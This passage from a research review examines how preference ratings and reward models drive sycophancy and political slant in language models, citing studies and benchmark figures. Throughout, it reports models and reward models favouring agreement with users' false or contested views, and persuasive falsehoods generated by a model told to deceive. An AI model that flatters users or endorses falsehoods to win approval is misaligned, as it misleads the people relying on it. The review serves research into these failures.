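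The researchers then compared the more consistent half of the annotators with the less consistent half. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. But that shift is the 13.19-point difference between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. The verdicts came from repeated samples of five annotators. Using only consistent annotators flipped the verdict on 17 prompts and using only inconsistent ones flipped it on 11, and it is unclear how these counts produce the 18.6%.

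The measure of consistency has a problem too. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A careful rater who gives a mild question about self-harm 10 points and a dangerous one 90 can look inconsistent, while someone who gives everything in the theme 95 looks consistent. This may partly explain why the more consistent annotators also gave higher harm ratings, a pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias in the inconsistent ones.

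Even so, some ratings don't reflect settled views, which complicates the account of how raters' views become rewards. A 60–40 split on abortion could come from two camps or a mild shared preference, but it could also come from a smaller committed group and many people who are more or less guessing. Guesses pull any measured effect of belief towards zero. If raters with settled views pick their own side 80% of the time, but three in ten of all choices are coin flips, their side wins only 71% of the time overall. Preferences formed on the spot may do more damage than guesses. If a certain phrasing often tips raters in the same direction, the reward model can learn to favour that phrasing.

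A developer might respond by keeping only consistent raters. Political leaning and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so there is no sign that this would remove one political side. But it might leave a higher proportion of people with firm convictions, whose ratings could depend more on which side an answer takes. Asking raters for their opinions only once would also miss temporary influences on their choices, such as stress, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect of biasing ratings.

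### Individual habits of moral labelling

In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) found that knowing who supplied a moral label helps a good deal in predicting it, which would not be the case if most disagreement about such labels were guesswork. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Agreement among the annotators was low to moderate.

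A standard language model that didn't take the annotator into account scored 62.6 out of 100 at predicting individual labels, on a measure that penalizes both missed labels and false alarms. Adding three numbers per annotator, for how readily that person uses each label, raised the score to 66.8. Letting the model learn how each annotator responds to different features of a tweet raised it to 72.8. So annotators differ both in how readily they use a label and in what they think it applies to.

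The gains were largest for authority and purity, followed by loyalty. Ren and colleagues note that these three concerns have narrower support across the political spectrum than care and fairness. This pattern fits the idea that political or moral outlook shapes the labels, but it could also mean that purity is harder to recognise in a short tweet, so annotators' personal habits have more influence. Some groups of annotators had no tweets in common, so some of the apparent differences between them may also come from the topics they worked on.

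The model that best predicted individual annotators' labels predicted the pooled labels less well than the standard model did. Ren and colleagues attribute this partly to having to guess how annotators would have labelled kinds of tweets they never saw. The creators of the tweet collection had recorded the annotators' politics and moral values, but Ren and colleagues had no access to those records, so they could not check whether the habits their model learned followed the annotators' beliefs.

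## What reward models prefer

Raters favor answers that match their own views, but a reward model's scores can differ from the ratings people would give. Researchers test a reward model by writing opposing answers to the same prompt and comparing their scores.

### The Claude 2 preference model

Sharma and colleagues ran the first detailed test in 2023, on the reward model behind Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from the TruthfulQA benchmark and a podcast about health myths, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 thought each was to be true.

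The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive. The researchers told an earlier model to deceive people, sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception, and kept the one that scored highest on another reward model. They compared this answer with a bare correction, which said little more than "I don't think that's right," and an explained correction, which gave reasons.

The Claude 2 reward model scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

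The 95% figure is weak evidence about agreement, because it comes from comparing a full paragraph with a sentence that explains nothing. The 45% figure comes from a fairer test, but the hardest level has only 33 misconceptions, so the figure is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. Some of those 33 may be true, such as the claims that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking and that processed food has made human diets worse. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some items may be true, and their sorting method would tend to put true items in the hardest group.

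They also showed each pair of answers, a persuasive falsehood and a correction with an explanation, to five crowdworkers, which gave 1,330 comparisons. The workers could not look anything up and were told only to choose the better answer. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model may have learned this weakness from people like them, though a reward model trained on perfect ratings might also make more mistakes on harder claims.

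A majority vote can reduce such mistakes. If each rater independently chooses the correction 60% of the time, a majority of five will choose it 68% of the time. On abortion, a majority vote would only strengthen whichever side had more raters.

### Selecting among ordinary answers

Few answers are as polished as those falsehoods, so Sharma and colleagues also tested the Claude 2 reward model on ordinary answers, using best-of-N sampling. For each prompt, the reward model chose among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Selection made the answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The researchers report no such improvement in a third test, where users asked for feedback on an argument they said they liked or disliked. That test is the closest of the three to a contested question, since nobody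 can look up how good an argument is.

The same reward model picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for honesty. It could therefore tell honest answers from agreeable ones better than its ordinary scores showed.

In a harder version, the researchers drew 4,096 answers to each misconception from the model they had told to deceive. Selection again reduced agreement with the user. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers still failed to refute the false claim. A perfect judge, who picked a truthful answer whenever there was one, would have failed only about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored another answer above an available truthful one.

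These results are consistent with each other if the direction of drift depends on the available answers, as the theory implies. A reward model can score corrections higher than ordinary agreeing answers and still give its highest scores to a few very persuasive falsehoods.

### Public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap in three small public reward models trained on human comparisons. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the assistant's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct any mistake. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

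The sign of the gap also predicted how best-of-N sampling would affect answers from a different model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one.

The reward models scored correcting answers higher on the other 60 to 70% of prompts. Some of the positive gaps may reflect style, because instructions to support a user can produce warmer or more confident writing, and the researchers did not adjust for length or tone. A few prompts may not contain a false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

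A reward model might also favour a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows how often each reward model favoured agreement with the user.

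| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led a standard ranking of reward models at the time, but a wrong suggestion still changed its preference in almost a third of cases. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, switched away from the right answer 40% of the time even when the user had endorsed that answer, so any extra text in the prompt may disrupt its scores. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never did this, so its 58% is much better evidence of a preference for agreement.

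Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the preference by finding a direction in the reward model's internal activity that tracked agreement with the user and subtracting it. The same method had reduced biases about length, hedging and the order of options. But when they applied it to agreement, they could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without reducing support for right ones or causing other problems.

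If a reward model doesn't represent justified and unjustified agreement separately, a preference for agreement learned on factual questions is more likely to carry over to moral ones. But Fein and colleagues tested only questions with known answers.

### Agreement on contested questions

No published study seems to have measured the reward gap on contested moral prompts. Sharma and colleagues used a list of misconceptions that includes some politically charged claims, such as that monopolies are always harmful or that overpopulation causes poverty, but they present these as factual errors.

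*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) is a related training study, although its reward used no human ratings. It reports that rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments, as judged by the model itself, made the model accept users' framing more often. The model also became more decisive but less accurate at identifying the morals of fables. A model can therefore become more accommodating on moral questions even when no rater prefers agreement.

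*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven public reward models on questions from American opinion surveys. In one experiment, Elle added a description of a person to each prompt, such as their party, ideology, religion or age. If the models rewarded agreement with the user's implied views, their scores should have moved toward the answers such people give in surveys. The effects were small, and most of the models matched a group's answers better without the description.

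That counts against a strong preference for agreement with implied views, at least in these models. But many of the descriptions, such as a person's sex or region, reveal little about their opinions. In the factual tests, scores changed when users stated an opinion on the question itself, and Elle didn't have users do this.

A direct test would need a prompt from each side and an answer for each side, giving four scores. Suppose a reward model produces these:

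| | Answer supports abortion rights | Answer opposes abortion |
|---|---|---|
| User supports abortion rights | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| User opposes abortion | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The answer supporting abortion rights scores 0.6 higher than the other answer with the first user and 0.2 lower with the second. The average of 0.6 and −0.2 is 0.2, which is the slant toward abortion rights. Half the distance between them is 0.4, which is the preference for agreement. The slant adds to the preference for agreement with the first user, giving a gap of 0.6, and subtracts from it with the second, giving a gap of 0.2. The calculation uses only differences between scores for the same prompt.

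Researchers could test this with the data Stray and colleagues released by running existing reward models on the one-sided answers and comparing the scores with the approval ratings from each side.

### Whose survey answers the scores match

Research on slant is further along. In Elle's main experiment, each reward model scored every possible answer to 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages using

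P(answer) = exp(r(answer)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

and compared the result with how 60 demographic groups had answered. A match of 1 means that the percentages are identical, and 0 means that they are as different as possible.

How closely the scores matched people overall depended mainly on the reward model. On PRISM, the international dataset of rated conversations, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The reward models were more consistent in how they ranked groups from best to worst matched. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between reward models was 0.67 across all groups, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The scores best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with strong political ideologies and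 members of some religious groups tended to rank lower.

The method may produce some of this pattern by itself. If a reward model's scores for the possible answers are close together, the formula turns them into nearly equal percentages, which resemble the answers of any evenly divided group. Suppose a reward model gives 55% to the liberal answer on a two-option question. Strong liberals choose that answer 90% of the time, strong conservatives 10%, and Southerners 48%. The reward model's match is 0.65 with strong liberals, 0.55 with strong conservatives, and 0.93 with Southerners. It leans left, but it matches Southerners best because they are divided.

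Multiplying every score by ten would greatly change these matches but not which answer scores highest, so the ranking of groups is weak evidence about which side a reward model favours. Elle points out that training depends on how answers rank against each other, and a simpler test of slant would compare opposing answers directly.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three public reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest model had the strongest lean, but the three also differed in training data and method, so size may not explain the difference.

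The statements in a pair are not perfectly matched. In an example from an MIT News article about the research, one statement says that paid family leave "should be mandated by law to support working parents", while the other says it should be voluntary and up to employers. Only the first gives a reason, which might lead a reward model to score it higher. Fulay and colleagues warn that text written by a language model can carry the model's own biases.

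They then trained new reward models on facts instead of preferences, using four datasets of true and false statements about subjects such as science, people and places. They searched the datasets for political content and removed the little they found. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset, which gave twelve reward models. In eleven of them, left-leaning statements scored higher on average.

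One possible explanation for the lean was wording. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to score both lower. The researchers checked this by training a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. Its scores showed a similar lean on the dataset that language models had written, but not on the other three. The researchers did not determine what caused the lean.

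The lean also varied by topic. The table combines their regression estimates of the general lean and the adjustment for each topic. Positive numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the patterns within each column are comparable.

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +1.37 | +0.07 |
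| Animal rights | +1.36 | +0.01 |
| Labour unions | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | +0.54 | +0.12 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The lean on climate change could partly reflect accuracy, since right-leaning statements may dispute established science. That explanation works less well for the death penalty, because the disagreement is largely moral and the two kinds of reward model lean in opposite directions.

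These results seem to conflict with Elle's finding that reward models best match Southerners and people with less schooling, mainly because the studies measured different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two opposing political statements scores higher. Elle measured how closely a whole spread of scores resembles a group's answers, on surveys that also cover science and personal relationships. One reward model can produce both results, as the example with Southerners shows. The choice of reward models can't fully explain the difference, because UltraRM, the largest model in Fulay and colleagues' comparison, was also one of Elle's seven.

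Neither study had a user state a view on the topic, but a model may still assume the user has one. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six assistants leaned left by default and moved right when the person asking was a conservative Republican. The paper interprets the default lean partly as accommodation to the kind of person who usually runs such tests. If reward models behave similarly, some of their apparent slant could be agreement with an assumed user.

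### Values inherited from the base model

Pre-training is another possible source of slant, since a reward model starts out as a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading public reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

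Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while Gemma-based ones did the same for words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the models scored answers to a question about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. In an earlier study, two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data differed in their top-scoring answers, which were variations of "Love" for the Gemma-based model and variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based one.

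The researchers found the same difference in the language models before they became reward models. Llama gave relatively more probability to achievement words and Gemma to relationship words, both in the pre-trained versions and in those trained to follow instructions.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In other runs, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from the other two after that many. Two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed greatly, although that team's method was designed to preserve some of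 the base model's abilities.

On a separate list of moral words, Llama-based reward models ranked authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Conservatives give more weight than liberals to authority, loyalty and sanctity, so each family favours a mixture of values associated with the left and the right. The results for authority, loyalty and sanctity are doubtful, because the same family ranked those words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Rankings of single words also can't show how a reward model would score two arguments about abortion.

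### How much is left for raters to explain

The experiments don't measure what share of a reward model's values comes from pre-training rather than preference data. Christian and colleagues compared base models with one another, so they could detect only values on which the models differ. If Llama, Gemma and Qwen all lean left because they learned from similar text, the comparison would not reveal it, and pre-training would matter more than the results suggest. The differences did shrink as training went on, so preference data can change a reward model's values. The two datasets they used had similar effects, but neither was chosen to represent raters with opposing views.

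A left lean in a reward model is weak evidence that its raters leaned left. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts leaned left without any preference ratings. UltraRM's lean may not reflect human raters either, because the project that produced it also produced UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from an AI.

Raters could have more influence on how reward models lean on particular topics. On animal rights, the preference-trained reward models leaned strongly left and the fact-trained ones hardly at all. On the death penalty, the two groups leaned in opposite directions. The preference data could explain these differences, but so could the base models, which also differed. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers would have to train reward models from one base model on the same pairs of answers, changing only whose choices they used.

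How often a reward model agrees with the user seems to depend more on its training than on its base model. Fein and colleagues tested two reward models of the same size that shared Skywork's training method but had different base models. The one built on Llama sided with a user's wrong answer 31% of the time, and the one built on Qwen did so 24% of the time. AllenAI's reward model, built on the same Llama model as Skywork's but trained differently, did so 58% of the time. The gap was therefore 7 percentage points between base models and 27 between training methods. The comparison is rough because each reward model was tested only on questions it could answer unaided. The two training methods may also differ in their prompts, candidate answers and filtering, so raters' choices may not account for all 27 points.

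## How models change when trained on such ratings

A reward model can favour agreement without changing the assistant much. The assistant may already agree with nearly everyone, or training may stop before the reward has much effect. Researchers can measure the change by testing a model before and after preference training. But few developers release the intermediate versions, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

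### Three models, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues used three model families, SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), whose developers had published a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each training stage. They ran three tests on the checkpoints. In SycEval, a model answers a mathematical or medical question and then receives an objection, and the score is the share of cases in which it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Perez and colleagues designed the opinion test, in which a user's biography reveals a view. ELEPHANT covers personal advice, and its score here averages measures of emotional validation, indirect language and acceptance of the user's framing.

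The table gives the scores as percentages. A higher score means more sycophancy by the test's own definition.

| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
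| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average rise was only 0.3 points. The fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained ones, and Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

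On the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would score 50%. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% before preference training and 92.0% after it, so the earlier training stages produced 83% of its final agreement above 50%.

Scores near 100% also have little room to rise, and the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of agreement, so odds are a fairer way to compare training stages. In Tülu 3, the odds that an answer sided with the user were 2.6 to 1 after pre-training, 5.6 to 1 after fine-tuning and 11.5 to 1 after preference training, so each of the last two stages roughly doubled the odds. At an optimisation strength of 5, agreeing answers would have to win only about 54% of comparisons to double the odds. Tülu 3 is the exception, since preference training multiplied OLMo 3's odds by only 1.15 and left SmolLM3's unchanged.

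### Opinions on philosophy and politics

Of the three tests, the opinion test is the closest to contested moral questions. It includes opinions about language research, but the philosophical and political ones are more relevant here.

| Model | Topic | Pre-trained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Philosophy | 77.7 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
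| SmolLM3 | Politics | 69.8 | 92.3 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| OLMo 3 | Philosophy | 74.1 | 88.9 | 90.3 | 95.0 |
| OLMo 3 | Politics | 62.8 | 70.1 | 75.2 | 93.0 |
| Tülu 3 | Philosophy | 75.9 | 77.2 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Tülu 3 | Politics | 66.6 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 93.1 |

Fine-tuning raised Tülu 3's agreement on politics by 20 points but barely changed its agreement on philosophy. Preference training then added 7.2 points to the model's overall score, mostly from philosophy. In OLMo 3, preference training added 2.2 points overall, mostly from politics.

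OLMo 3's largest increase came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, when its overall score rose by 11.7 points and its political score by 17.8. If the rewards at that stage depended only on whether an answer was correct, raters' opinions on abortion could not have influenced them. Training a model to work out the answer a prompt calls for might teach it to treat a user's biography as a clue, but this is only a guess. SmolLM3's agreement also rose, from 71% to 96%, during a round of training on reasoning examples before fine-tuning. However, the kind of reinforcement learning used on OLMo 3 added just 1.5 points to Tülu 3's score.

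The scores leave out answers that took no clear side. If preference training taught a model to explain both sides of the abortion debate more often, the scores would not reflect that improvement.

### Advice and moral verdicts

OLMo 3's average score on ELEPHANT rose, but some of the benchmark's measures fell. On Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, preference training raised emotional validation from 74% to 88% and indirect language from 66% to 84%, but lowered acceptance of the writer's framing from 88% to 71%. The model became more comforting, but it also questioned the writer's account more often. Yang and colleagues' average leaves out the framing scores for these posts and for the advice questions, both of which fell.

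They also asked the models for moral verdicts, which the nine comparisons omit too. The models read 1,591 pairs of posts, each pair describing one dispute from both sides, and judged whether the writer of each post was at fault. The table shows how often a model cleared both parties.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
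| OLMo 3 | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

A model that clears both parties contradicts itself no matter who was at fault, so the test doesn't require an agreed moral answer. But a model that answers "not at fault" by default would produce the same result as one that sides with each writer. Tülu 3 seems to have this default, since its final version cleared the writer in 99.4% of the posts where the Reddit community had blamed them.

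SmolLM3's improvement is more informative. Some of its answers contained no usable verdict and counted as not sycophantic, but when it did give a verdict, it cleared writers the community had blamed 92% of the time before preference training and 66% after. Its score rose again in the final version, which its developers made by merging the preference-trained model with another checkpoint.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a moral test with a better control. A user gives a first-person account of a moral situation, and the researchers insert a verdict as the assistant's reply, running a version of each conversation for each possible verdict. The user then states an opinion, challenges the verdict without giving one, or says something neutral. A model that changes its verdict as often after the neutral remark as after the opinion is inconsistent rather than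 sycophantic. The researchers applied the test to 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pre-training, across 30 model lineages.

### Whose preferences the models learned

People did not make most of the choices in these three models' preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a GPT model judged the answers for Tülu 3. OLMo 3's data combines choices by a GPT model with pairs from delta learning, which treats a stronger model's answer as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected. SmolLM3's developers built their preference data from Tülu 3's collection. The checkpoint results therefore show what a modern preference stage does, but they do not directly test human raters.

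The same paper also found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. On its measure, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. That rate must have started below 50%, whereas OLMo 3 was already near 80% on Yang and colleagues' opinion test, which left less room for a rise. But the odds of agreement on the opinion test grew by only 15%, so a lack of room doesn't explain the whole difference. The kind of agreement each test measures probably matters too.

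The researchers then trained OLMo 3 on each part of its preference data separately. Training on the choices made by a GPT model reproduced less than half of the effect. Training on the pairs from delta learning produced more sycophancy than training on the full dataset, although nobody had compared the answers in those pairs to pick the better one. The result could be predicted from how sycophantic the model that wrote the chosen answers was, relative to the one that wrote the rejected answers. A model can apparently learn to agree with users from the tendencies of the models that wrote its training data, even when the data is neutral.

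Other studies differ on which training stage contributes most to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training amplified sycophancy. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* cites a study of OLMo 2, an earlier model, that points to pre-training instead. That model began to respond to answers suggested in the prompt within its first few billion tokens (word fragments) of pre-training.

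### Agreement inside the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the data. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded each model's internal activity when it gave the answer that agreed with the user and when it gave the other answer. The average difference between the two defines a direction in that activity. To test whether this direction represents sycophancy, they shifted each model's activity along it on 20 test prompts. The shift raised an AI judge's sycophancy score by 26.5 points out of 100 for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for OLMo 3.

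They then measured how far examples from each stage's training data moved the model along that direction. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples had similar average scores in SmolLM3. Preference examples scored higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. SmolLM3 was also trained on 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs, OLMo 3 on 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during fine-tuning.

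Preference training learns from the difference between the two answers in each pair, so average scores are a poor guide to what it teaches. If both answers about abortion are equally flattering, the pair does not train the model to flatter more. Chosen answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, by 0.020 to 0.025 units. The difference was small but distinguishable from zero, and it also appeared with a direction taken from the pre-trained model. Preference training therefore favoured the direction, even though the test scores did not always rise.

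The direction may track a friendly tone as well as agreement, so it isn't clear that it represents sycophancy specifically. In two of the three models, the highest-scoring dataset consisted of mathematical word problems about people, including one in which a Mr Johnson takes his three children to a swimming pool. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data often contains named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

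Yang and colleagues acknowledge another problem with tracing sycophancy to a stage of training. Much of the fine-tuning data came from more advanced models that had already gone through preference training. If human raters taught those models to agree with users, fine-tuning on their answers could pass on this tendency, which would then appear to originate in fine-tuning. The developers of the advanced models have not published enough detail about their training for anyone to check.

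As a preliminary test, the researchers scored the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a set of Reddit replies ranked by users' votes. It scored lower on the direction than either the fine-tuning data or the preference data. This is only weak evidence against human preferences being the original source, because Reddit replies are usually less cheerful than an assistant's answers.

### When preference training changes a moral stance

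Agreement with the user is only one possible effect of biased ratings. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's positions through training to find out when it acquires a slant. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, from PRISM's prompts. The model answered every question five times at each checkpoint, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, opposed or neutral on the issue.

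Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, made it 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers on immigration. Most of that change happened in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, barely increased neutral answers but raised supportive ones by 15 points.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on WildChat made the model more neutral because the dataset's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences, so this is a plausible case of the indirect influence that Yang and colleagues could not rule out, although here the model inherited a habit of neutrality.

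The researchers then continued training on human choices from HH-RLHF or AI ratings from UltraFeedback, using three preference-training methods. The model's stance on abortion hardly changed with either dataset. The HH-RLHF experiment is one of the few direct tests of whether ordinary human ratings change a model's moral position. The conclusion that preference training has little effect on values holds less well for climate change. With UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 20 points under one method and 27 under another, more than the 15-point change that Alpaca produced on immigration.

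When models' stances did not change, it was probably because the chosen and rejected answers usually took the same side. Most pairs differed in length, tone or style. Even raters with strong moral preferences may therefore leave a model's stance unchanged if they rarely get to choose between opposing answers.

When moral values and style vary together in preference data, a model may learn the style. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models up to 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might, for example, always prefer a formal option that avoided harm to an informal one that promoted justice. The researchers then swapped the styles, so that the informal option avoided harm, and asked which option the user would pick. The models followed the moral value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They saw the choices in a prompt and were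 not trained on them, so the result is only a hint about the effects of preference training.

Bhatia and colleagues confirmed that opposing answers matter by creating 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The supporting answer always won in one version of the data and always lost in the other. This is the extreme case of the earlier example of independent raters, with every rater on the same side.

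The results depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation greatly strengthened a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way toward a stance it had rarely taken. A version of reinforcement learning from human feedback hardly changed the model's stance on immigration in either case, apparently because of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. These results fit the reweighting formula, in which a firm initial tendency or a low optimisation strength limits the change.

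In an earlier experiment, *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used direct preference optimization to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on right-leaning preference data. The model moved to the right on the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. Preference training can therefore change the political views a model expresses, at least when someone selects the data for that purpose.

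### Training on one group's ratings

Training copies of a model on different groups' ratings is a more direct way to study raters' influence. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to prompts about gender on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Conservatives rated the answers more emotionally aware than liberals did, Black participants rated them more emotionally aware than white participants did, and men rated them less toxic than women did.

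The researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They repeated the experiment with seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models trained on white and Black participants' ratings was about the same. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

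Models trained on ratings from groups that gave higher scores for emotional awareness showed less of it. This may be because stricter raters drew a clearer line between good and bad answers. Greater agreement within a group doesn't explain the pattern, at least going by the toxicity ratings. Liberals agreed with one another more than conservatives did, but white participants agreed less than Black participants, and both liberals' and white participants' ratings produced models with more emotional awareness.

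Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness had no significant effect on models' toxicity, and training on women's ratings of toxicity had no significant effect on their emotional awareness. These results give no evidence that a model trained on a group's ratings of one subject will adopt the group's whole outlook. However, the researchers measured tone and offensiveness, not whether a model sided with liberals or conservatives on any question.

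Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for training only on answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating provides more training data, but averaging the ratings for each answer reduced toxicity almost as much (0.229), which suggests that a majority vote discards useful information about how divided the raters were.

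A small exploratory experiment with PRISM tested whether a model could pick up raters' national opinions from their ratings of everyday conversations. Researchers trained four copies of a model with half a billion parameters, each on about 600 pairs rated by people in one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico), and left out conversations about values or controversies. On international opinion surveys, none of the copies matched its own raters' country reliably better than it matched the others. A classifier told the American and British copies apart by writing style with 53% accuracy, close to chance. With so small a model and so little data, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also provides little evidence about what happens when people rate answers about abortion itself.

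No one seems to have published an experiment that involved training otherwise identical models on the choices of people with opposing moral views and then measuring the models' positions. The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected could make this possible, since people on both sides of each issue rated the same answers. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each side's ratings and a third copy on both sides' ratings, then question each copy while posing as a supporter, an opponent and a neutral user.

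### AI judges with written instructions

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of human raters to judge answers, and give it a rubric, a written list of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for desirable qualities can accidentally reward agreement. They selected 20 of 3,602 values from a catalogue of real conversations with an AI, choosing ones that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

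Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers also made a second rubric that rewarded the opposite quality.

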